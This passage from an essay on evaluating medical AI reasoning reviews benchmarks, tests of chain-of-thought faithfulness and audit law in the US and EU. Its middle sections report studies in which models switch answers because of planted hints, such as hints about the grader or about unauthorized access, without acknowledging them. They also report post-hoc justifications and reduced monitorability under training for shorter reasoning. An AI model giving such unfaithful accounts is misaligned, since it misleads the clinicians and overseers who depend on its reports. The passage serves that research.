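On MedQA-MM, accuracy fell to 5.21% without the image and to 12.33% with only the options. Both scores are below the 20% or so expected from random guessing, most likely because the selection favored questions that models got wrong without the image. That would lower the text-only score even if no option had been repaired. A model that played no part in the selection would probably score closer to 20%. The paired edits, with effects of 3.5 to 6.6 points, are a better guide to how much the cues matter.

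The models averaged 26.59% on MedQA-MM when given the image, question and options, slightly less than the 28.47% they averaged without the question. A high score would be impressive because the benchmark blocks most shortcuts, but a low score proves little about reasoning because errors can have other causes. Medical experts sorted 70 of the errors by main cause and attributed 29 to problems with the question or data, 21 to failures of reasoning and 15 to misreading the image.

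### Grading the steps as well as the answer

All of these tests rely on a model's answers to show how it reached them. Another approach is to read the model's written reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from public collections. Medical experts agreed on step-by-step reasoning for each question, which other experts or a language model could then compare with a model's reasoning.

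The comparison separates the quality of a model's reasoning from the correctness of its answer, which an ordinary score does not do. In one of the paper's cases, a response about croup reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning that included false statements about X-ray signs. In another, Llama-3.3-70B followed part of the experts' reasoning but chose the wrong answer. An exam would give full marks to the first response and none to the second, although the second might be more useful to a doctor who could spot where it went wrong.

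Experts scored the reasoning of twelve models on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages ranged from 0.453 to 0.759. MedGemma-27B scored highest, ahead of the larger o3 and DeepSeek-R1, but it had one of the largest drops in score when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options. Writing a good argument and finding an answer unaided are evidently different abilities. The ranking may be unfair to o3 because OpenAI hides the model's full chain of thought, so the experts could assess only the explanation in its response.

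Expert grading took about 62 hours, while GPT-4o-mini did the same work in 52 minutes. When it had the experts' steps to compare against, its ranking of the models closely matched theirs (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Without those steps, the correlation was only 0.06, and all twelve models got high marks. So a language model can grade reasonably well, but in this study it needed the experts' steps to do so. Very small models graded leniently even with those steps.

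A high score here means the written argument contains what experts expect. As with the recall of doctors' reasons in *MedCaseReasoning*, a low score doesn't always mean bad reasoning, because a model may reach the answer by a valid route that the experts didn't write down.

A newer model can argue well and still get important details wrong. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior trainee on a postgraduate orthopedic exam. When its answers were correct, its reasoning was usually good, but it invented or misrepresented a third of its references, which a grader who checked only the logic would have missed.

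#### Assessing how a model works through a case

Even a full set of correct steps may leave out things doctors are supposed to do. A model could diagnose croup correctly without considering epiglottitis, asking whether the boy was drooling, or stating what findings would change the diagnosis. *Process-based assessment* scores these behaviors separately.

*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) introduces REACT-AI, a 13-part scale for rating clinical reasoning. The parts cover areas such as gathering and interpreting information and reflecting on one's own reasoning. Each part has a written description of the behavior at each level, so raters don't have to rely on a general impression.

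Earlier studies suggest that models have weaknesses that their final answers don't show. Agha and colleagues cite one in which 21 recent models usually reached the right diagnosis but were weaker at listing alternatives and handling uncertainty. Another examined 1,453 cases and found that models often skipped critical steps. But each study used its own scale, so it is hard to compare their results or track progress over time.

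The planned study will test six models with and without extended thinking. In four of them, the researchers can switch the thinking on or off without changing the model. This makes the comparison cleaner than Bedi and colleagues', which compared reasoning models with different, standard models. Medical students answered the five opening cases in the first half of 2026, and a panel of expert clinicians will answer the same ones. Language models will help with the scoring, but none may score a model from its own family.

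The researchers expect results in winter 2027. The limiting factor may be how well human raters agree. Clinicians using an earlier version of the scale reached an agreement of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the new study, the researchers will rely on the automated judges only if the judges' agreement is at least 0.60, which is higher than the clinicians reached on the earlier scale.

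Agha and colleagues are also explicit that they will score the quality of the written reasoning and not its faithfulness.

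## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Clinicians can judge the quality of a model's reasoning by reading it, but they can't tell from the text alone what determined the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of rating scales, therefore recommends testing faithfulness in separate experiments, in which researchers change the case or the reasoning and record what happens to the answer.

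### One patient, three explanations

A 15-year-old who takes sertraline (an antidepressant) and haloperidol (an antipsychotic) develops rigid muscles and a fever after surgery. The carbon dioxide in the patient's breath is about twice the normal level. The right treatment is dantrolene, because these signs suggest malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to some anesthetics.

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave this exam question to two versions of the same model, adding a sentence that claimed doctors most often choose cyproheptadine, a treatment for serotonin syndrome. The sentence swayed both versions. One cited it as the reason for its answer, while the other argued for cyproheptadine on clinical grounds.

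The table below uses invented wording for those two explanations and adds a third, hypothetical one.

| Explanation | What determined the answer | Plausible? | Medically correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline can cause serotonin syndrome, with fever and rigidity, so give cyproheptadine | The added sentence | Yes | No | No |
| Doctors usually choose cyproheptadine here, so I did too | The added sentence | No | No | Yes |
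| Exhaled carbon dioxide is 85, so give dantrolene | The model remembered the exam question | Not to most readers | Yes | No |

The serotonin explanation reads well, and sertraline can cause serotonin syndrome, but the explanation doesn't account for the carbon dioxide. The dantrolene explanation is right but would persuade only someone who already knows the sign.

Plausibility therefore depends on the reader. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate replies from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. The physicians couldn't see how the models had reached their replies, so their ratings measure correctness, although the paper describes them as measures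 of faithfulness.

### Planting a hint

In a *planted-hint test*, researchers add something that influences the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a question once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a wrong option. They keep only the cases where the model switches to that option, and calculate

$$\text{acknowledgment rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hinted option}}$$

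One test adds a hint to a question and measures how often the written reasoning mentions the hint when the answer switches. If 40 of 100 answers switch and the reasoning for 10 of those 40 mentions the hint, the rate is 25%. When Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models.

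Young used 498 general-knowledge and science questions and found 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning behind each one depended on the hint. The share judged to depend on it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
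|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The choice of method changes the results, including the ranking of models. With the professor hint, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half of it relied on the professor's opinion. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with keywords and the panel, but seventh with Claude as the judge.

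DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in this study, nearly double its 2025 rate. The increase doesn't show that the model improved, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the company serving the model may have updated it. An acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hints and the judging method.

A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning blocks but only 28.6% of their final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but the prompt asked for exactly one answer, so many final responses may have been too short to include it. A hospital that stored only the final responses would lose most of these mentions.

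### What silence about a hint proves

If a hint changed the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning is at best incomplete. Someone who read only the reasoning would not know that the hint had mattered.

But the hint may not have caused every switch. Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer, and with four options, about a third of random switches away from the right answer would land on the hinted one. With the hint about an earlier conversation, there were only 650 switches to the hinted option in 5,976 attempts. If 6% of the answers had changed at random, about 120 of those switches would be coincidences, with no influence to acknowledge. Lewis-Lim and colleagues adjust for such coincidences, while Young counts every switch to the hinted option.

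When a model doesn't mention a hint, its written argument may still have affected the answer. The hint might lead the model to consider an option, and the argument it then writes might settle the choice. The omission also doesn't prove that the model was trying to conceal anything.

A model that acknowledges every hint in these tests could still fail to mention a scanner mark that swayed its reading of an X-ray, because the hints are mostly sentences, which are easy to repeat in writing. Models also leave out influences on their answers when nobody has planted a hint. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* cites research that found after-the-fact justifications in response to realistic prompts, at rates that varied widely between models.

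### Hints in medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to 100 medical licensing questions, telling the model that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in its explanations in about half of these tests, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never did.

A hint this direct is close to an instruction, so following it may be weak evidence about a model's clinical judgment. It is more worrying that the written reasoning leaves out the hint, because a doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis when asking for a second opinion might receive an explanation that seems to confirm it from the patient's findings alone.

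Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with subtler hints. QwQ-32B acknowledged the hints up to 84% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 20% to 30% of the time. The models least often acknowledged hints hidden in structured data and hints about their own earlier answers, doing so less than 10% of the time on average. Young also found that models acknowledged hints about an earlier answer least often. But QwQ-32B ranked second to last in that study, so a good score on one set of hints may not carry over to another.

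(The formula in *MedOmni-45°* divides by all hinted questions, including those where the answer didn't change. A rate of 84% would then mean that QwQ-32B switched to the hinted option at least 84% of the time, yet the paper describes it as better than average at resisting hints. The published rates are therefore probably shares of the switched answers.)

### Removing the evidence a model cites

Another test removes a finding that the model cited. If the model's written reasoning bases a diagnosis of croup on a barking cough, deleting the cough from the case should make that diagnosis less likely. Afolabi and colleagues prompted the models to quote the part of the case behind each reasoning step, then blanked out those passages one at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

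Blanking out quotes slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models, so it harmed more answers than it improved. The reported rate of improvement is higher than the rate of harm only because the two are calculated on different groups of questions. ChatGPT's rate of improvement, for example, comes from the eight questions it had originally answered wrong, and its rate of harm from the other 92.

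A stable answer doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is unfaithful either. The boy with croup also has a hoarse voice and noisy breathing, so a doctor who relied partly on the cough could have reached the same diagnosis without hearing about it.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time overall, 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. They conclude that correct answers often come from shortcuts that the model then justifies in clinical language.

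Their own results suggest another explanation. They also reworded the questions without intending to change the clinical content, and the answers often changed anyway.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
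| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept, so some of the changes after a removal are probably ordinary instability. Instability could also explain the gap between correct and wrong answers, because an answer in which the model has low confidence is more likely both to be wrong and to change after any edit.

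### Changing the case and damaging the reasoning

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. In one example, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness in its reasoning and gave the same answer.

They made many such edits to age, sex, severity and negation. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could analyze, after 72.9% of the edits the reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer didn't change. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was usually still defensible. The failure to mention the new detail is therefore more informative than the unchanged answer, but good reasoning doesn't have to repeat every detail, such as a patient's age when it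 has no bearing on the question.

Xu and colleagues also deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning itself, and accuracy barely changed in most models. They call such reasoning *decorative*, meaning that it doesn't affect the answer. Unfaithful reasoning, by contrast, misdescribes what produced the answer. Decorative reasoning can still accurately describe the model's reasons and help a doctor check the answer.

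Medical fine-tuning did not clearly improve results on the mention test. Three of the four medical models had rates of 68% to 96%, similar to those of the general models. The fourth, Meditron-7B, scored 26%, but mainly because its answers changed without the reasoning mentioning the edit.

#### Edited findings on medical scans

*Position, Not Provenance* (2026), by Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, found that reasoning had more influence on the answers. They edited one finding in a model's reasoning about a medical image, for example changing an enlarged heart to a normal one, and checked whether the yes-or-no answer changed to match. When the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the edit 73.5% of the time and MedGemma's 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing the findings altered at most 3.3% of answers.

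When the prompt presented the same edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time and MedGemma 55.9%. A test that presents edited reasoning as outside evidence can therefore greatly underestimate how much a model uses its own reasoning.

The experiment by Bhowal and colleagues shows that LLaVA-Med's answer usually agrees with the reasoning it has just written. But that reasoning averaged only 11 words, and if the question is whether the heart is enlarged, a sentence saying that it is enlarged already gives the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the image or the wording of the question led the model to write that sentence. Bhowal and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that an auditor who reads such reasoning is reading what produced the answer.

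The results also varied by type of finding. When the edit swapped left and right, LLaVA-Med changed its answer to match 17% of the time and MedGemma 47%, though these figures come from only 29 and 38 questions respectively. An auditor who reads "left lung" in the record can't assume that the side affected the answer.

### Do larger models rely on their steps more?

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and reworded models' written reasoning. They found that on many tasks, larger models depended on it less. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), Xin found that larger models depended on it more in a task designed to need written steps.

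The task is to keep track of four letters in four boxes. Suppose the boxes contain A, B, C, D and the first instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 2, which gives B, A, C, D. Xin replaces this step with a wrong arrangement, such as C, A, B, D, and lets the model continue. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the written step gets C, A, D, B, while a model that has kept track of the boxes internally can still get the right answer, B, A, D, C.

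The results for the Qwen3 models with further training after pretraining were:

| Model size (parameters) | Model's own steps correct | Followed the edit, all problems | Followed the edit, where own steps were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23% | 18% | 44% |
| 1.7 billion | 93% | 85% | 86% |
| 4 billion | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

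A model that can't do the swaps can't follow an edit correctly, so growing ability explains part of the trend. The last column reduces this effect by counting only problems where the model's own steps had been right, and the trend remains. Versions without the further training gave similar results from 4 billion parameters upward.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Larger models can answer many ordinary questions without writing anything, so damaging their written reasoning has little effect on their answers. In Xin's task, without written steps, no model with up to 14 billion parameters did better than chance on four or more swaps. Young studied a separate question, whether models acknowledge hints, and found no clear relationship with model size.

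Newer and stronger models can skip the written steps on some tasks that seem to need them. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, gave 100 school math problems to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Without written steps, the models gave the same answers as they had with them in 46% to 74% of cases. Mehta counts these cases as unfaithful, but they show only that the models didn't need to write the steps down.

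Many medical exam questions may be similar. Xu and colleagues found that asking models to reason typically did not improve accuracy, and Llama-3.1-8B did 12 points worse. Thapa and colleagues, however, found that the same model did 7 points better when it reasoned first. Whether written steps help evidently depends on the questions and the prompt as well as the model.

### Training for shorter reasoning

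Long reasoning is expensive, so developers train models to write less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models this way, using reinforcement learning on math problems with several kinds of length limit. They then measured two things that people often conflate.

Their measure of *faithfulness* is how well the reasoning helps another model predict what the first model will do in similar cases. If $a_0$ is the share of correct predictions without the reasoning and $a_1$ the share with it, the score is

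$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

An improvement from 70% to 80% scores 33%, since it removes a third of the errors. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 comparisons, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. One model originally predicted diabetes mostly from a patient's glucose level, and its written reasoning emphasized glucose. After training, the reasoning still emphasized glucose, but the answers followed it less reliably, and the score for that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

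Shorter reasoning didn't always have this effect. One method cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and slightly raised its score.

The researchers also measured *monitorability*, meaning whether another model can detect from the reasoning that a planted cue changed the answer. Monitorability was mostly preserved. On medical questions with misleading claims about what colleagues or most doctors think, the detection score usually fell by 0.1 or less on a 0-to-1 scale, but under the tightest length limit it fell by more than 0.2 in all three models.

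Much of that larger drop came from two changes in the text. With Qwen3-8B, the share of cued answers with no sign of the cue rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as support for a conclusion already reached. For example, it wrote, "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A keyword search would count this as an acknowledgment, but a reader would think the model had reached its conclusion independently.

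### What an auditor may infer

When a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, the written reasoning is strong evidence of how it got from one step to the next. An auditor can test whether the model needs the steps by asking for the answer alone, and whether the answer depends on them by changing a step and seeing if the answer changes too. If a model that needs written steps to calculate a child's infusion rate records the wrong weight and then gives the wrong rate, the wrong weight probably explains the error. But the steps don't show why the model wrote the wrong weight.

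When the model can reach its answer without writing out the steps, the text is closer to a statement of possible reasons. An auditor can still check it for medical errors, and a statement that a colleague's suggestion decided the answer is useful evidence. But if the text doesn't mention such an influence, the auditor can't conclude that there was none. To test whether a clinical finding affected the answer, someone has to change the finding and rerun the case, preferably several times, and compare the results with those from rewordings that keep the meaning the same.

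An auditor shouldn't assume that earlier test results still apply after answer-only fine-tuning. Lobo and colleagues found that such training could make a small model's answers depend less on its reasoning. It can also teach a model to answer directly where it once needed to write the steps. The written steps might then look the same but affect the answer much less. None of the medical tests in this section compared the same model before and after answer-only fine-tuning, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model this way would have to repeat the tests itself.

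## What does an audit of medical AI need, and does it need reasons?

An auditor who can't take a model's written reasoning at face value can still examine the system's *results* across many patients, including how often it was right and for whom. The auditor can also examine the *documentation* of its data and testing. The *basis of one recommendation*, or what led the model to its answer for a particular patient, is the hardest to examine. People who ask for auditable medical AI often don't specify which of these they want, and an audit of one can miss a problem that an audit of another would catch.

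### One missed diagnosis, examined three ways

In the invented hospital described earlier, one scanner prints a mark on its images, and staff usually send sicker patients to that scanner. A model has learned to diagnose the disease whenever the mark appears. Suppose the hospital scans 1,000 people, half of whom have the disease. One man with the disease goes to the other scanner. His image shows a shadow in the lung but no mark, and the model reports clear lungs and no disease.

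In an audit of results, he is one of 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A careful auditor might compare the two scanners:

| Scanner | Sick patients | Sick patients found | Healthy patients | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the mark | 475 | 475 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Prints no mark | 25 | 0 | 475 | 0 | 95% |

The model's accuracy is the same on both scanners, so even comparing accuracy by scanner would look reassuring. But the model finds 100% of sick patients on one scanner and 0% on the other. To see this failure, the auditor has to think of splitting the results by scanner and then look at the sick patients separately.

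The documentation would show that all the training scans came from one hospital with two scanners. If it also described how staff chose which scanner to use, an experienced reader might suspect a shortcut. For the COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, a list of data sources was enough to raise that suspicion, because the positive and negative images came from different places. But documents like these can only show that a shortcut was available, and can't establish whether the model learned it.

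A radiologist who checks the model's explanation against the image will see the shadow and reject the diagnosis. Of the three audits, only this one can help the man. But it probably won't reveal the cause of the error, because the explanation doesn't mention the mark and the radiologist will assume the model overlooked a faint shadow. To find the cause, someone would have to add the mark to the man's image, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

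The shortcut is even harder to detect when the model is right. If a patient has both the mark and the shadow, the model gives a correct diagnosis and may give an explanation that describes the shadow. The diagnosis counts as a success in an audit of results, and the radiologist agrees with the whole explanation.

### In US law, reasons are a way out of device regulation

Under a provision Congress added in 2016 (U.S. Code, title 21, section 360j), software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the developer intends it to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and so not rely primarily on any of them.

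If software fails this test, it is a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates for safety and effectiveness. A developer can therefore either give clinicians a basis they can review or accept the FDA's oversight.

The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images, so a vision-language model that interprets X-rays is a device no matter how well it explains its output.

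For other software, the FDA explained how it applies the test in non-binding guidance revised in January 2026. FDA (2026) recommends that developers provide documentation that states the intended users and patients, identifies the information the software needs, and describes its method, data and validation in plain language. It also recommends that each output include relevant information about the individual patient, such as missing or unexpected values.

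Software for urgent decisions fails the test because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA also points to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. Software that read the X-ray of the boy with croup would be a device for two reasons, since it would analyze an image and his struggle to breathe makes the decision urgent.

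In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and the labeling covers its purpose, users and outputs. Despite this disclosure, the FDA would still regulate it as a device, because clinicians can't tell which information it takes from the patient's record, can't judge whether its results apply to their own patients, and aren't told the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

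"Influenced" is a causal word, the closest the guidance comes to requiring faithful reasoning. But the FDA describes no test of whether the variables a developer names are the ones that influenced the output.

The statute is ambiguous here because "basis" can mean either the evidence that supports a recommendation or whatever produced it. In conventional software these are often the same. In another of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a published guideline. The match supports the recommendation and also produced it. In a language model the two can differ, as the tests with planted hints showed.

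Congress wanted clinicians to use their own judgment, and a sound argument with good sources may let them do that even if the model reached its answer some other way. An unfaithful explanation could therefore satisfy the test. This gives developers an awkward incentive to add fluent written reasoning, which might help keep a text-only model outside device regulation while revealing nothing about its shortcuts. Congress did let the FDA regulate otherwise exempt software if the agency finds that serious harm is reasonably likely.

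The FDA has not settled how to regulate generative models that are medical devices. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess risk, evaluate products before sale and monitor them afterward (FDA, 2026). The proposed framework rates a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in principle in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether some of these devices should have to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks. Such a test would audit results, much like a licensing exam, and would have the same weaknesses as exams.

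### The 31 facts that vendors no longer have to supply

While the FDA was considering new requirements, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) removed some of its requirements for certifying electronic health record software. It did so in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5.

Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed in validation and how the developer would monitor it. The HTI-5 rule ends this duty on December 28, 2026. It also ends developers' duty to manage the tools' risks and, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule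 to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), their duty to keep the attributes up to date.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety falls under the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some replied that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that choose tools and monitor their safety, not clinicians at the bedside. TechTarget reported that the American Hospital Association also disagreed with the removal.

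The commenters have the better argument about who needs the information. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a sepsis alert from Epic, a large vendor of health records, at the University of Michigan's hospital. The alert missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it went off in 18% of all hospital stays, and it performed much worse than the developer's figures suggested. Hospitals need the developer's figures to make that comparison, and from now on they may have to secure them by contract.

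HTI-5 didn't take away anyone's right to a model's reasons, though. The attributes described each tool as a whole, so a doctor could not have used them to learn why an alert went off for a particular patient.

### Europe asks for logs, instructions and oversight

The EU's AI Act (2024) treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an outside body before sale. The Act's requirements for these systems cover all three objects of audit, but unevenly.

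The EU AI Act requires developers to document their data, design and testing. The system must also record events automatically throughout its life, and developers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log for remote biometric identification, including the input that led to a match, but has no such list for medical systems. A hospital that wants to rerun a disputed case needs the exact input, the model version and the output, so it must make sure the log contains them. Six months is also short, because a patient may not discover a missed diagnosis until years later.

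Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. Neither article requires the system to write out its reasoning or sets a standard of faithfulness for any reasoning it writes.

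Article 86 comes closer, because it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. But it applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, but not ordinary diagnosis. Where the right applies, the hospital or agency must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It could do so without knowing what happened inside the model.

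These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the separate list of uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

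The strongest European demand for a true account of a decision comes from data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be. Researchers do something similar when they change a finding in a case and rerun it.

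This right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it usually doesn't apply when a doctor really makes the final decision. However, in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A hospital whose doctors nearly always follow the model therefore might not be able to assume that the right doesn't apply.

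### What reasons are good for

A patient who wants to *contest a decision* needs something specific to dispute. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment before patients receive them. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved at least 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%, and more if they also overturned some of its approvals.

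Those figures are a good audit of results, and they needed no explanations from the AI. But they don't help an individual patient show that she was wrongly refused. If the stated reason is that she never tried physical therapy, she can send in records showing that she did.

This works only if the decision depends on the reason. A model that would have refused her anyway can produce a different reason once she has rebutted the first. An institution can fix this without looking inside the model by committing to approve the request if the stated reason turns out to be false. Courts work somewhat like this. A judge's written reasons may not describe how she was persuaded, but an appeal court can overturn the judgment if those reasons are bad.

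Auditors can also use a model's reasons to find errors that its results would hide. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model consisted of rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

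A test on past patients would have confirmed the rule. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rule, and they decided not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see. This is strong evidence for readable models but weaker evidence for written reasoning, because the rules were the model itself, while a chain of thought is text that a model produces.

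The remaining purpose is *assigning responsibility*. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, where nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a system. She distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, and proposes assigning duties for each stage of a system's life.

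In October 2026, provider groups urged the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

Even an unfaithful explanation matters to this dispute, because it was part of the information the doctor had. If it described a fracture that wasn't in the image, she could have noticed the error. If it was medically sound and fitted the patient, it is harder to blame her for trusting it. To decide whether the developer was at fault, investigators will usually need the test results and logs more than the explanation.

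### The case for accuracy alone

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument against requiring explanations from medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding its mechanism. The justification for both drugs is evidence that they help patients. London argues that medicine's causal theories are often incomplete or wrong, so requiring explanations can favor a system with a satisfying explanation over one that performs better. He would instead require careful testing of a system's accuracy for a specific use.

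A treatment can harm patients even when the explanation for using it is plausible and partly correct. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because they believed that irregular beats led to sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in a trial of two of them in 1,498 patients, Echt and colleagues (1991) reported 63 deaths among patients who took the drugs and 26 among those who took a placebo.

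However, the comparison with drugs doesn't hold for shortcuts. Aspirin works in much the same way in two hospitals, so a good trial in one is useful evidence for the other. The scanner mark predicts disease only where staff send sicker patients to a particular machine, and it can stop doing so when the hospital buys a new scanner. London's standard can cover this if "a specific use" includes the hospital, the equipment and the patients, but then a single validation study doesn't establish much, and testing has to continue as long as the system is in use.

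Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) raise a different objection to explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They doubt that existing methods supply reasons for individual patients, though they don't dispute that such reasons would be useful. Their main example is the heat map, which colors the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. A map might highlight a region of the lung on a chest X-ray, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia there, to the border of the heart, or to some feature that no radiologist would use. Doctors tend to assume that the model responded to what they would have looked for.

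They conclude that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead, and that explanation methods are better suited to developers looking for faults in a model. DeGrave and colleagues' work on X-rays supports the second point. They looked for faults using influence maps across many images, and checked what they found by changing the images.

Ghassemi and her coauthors wrote before language models could produce fluent clinical reasoning. Written reasoning fills part of the gap they describe, since it can name the finding as well as its location. But a doctor can't tell from the text whether the model used that finding to reach its answer, so their main objection still applies.

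### Do explanations help doctors reject wrong advice?

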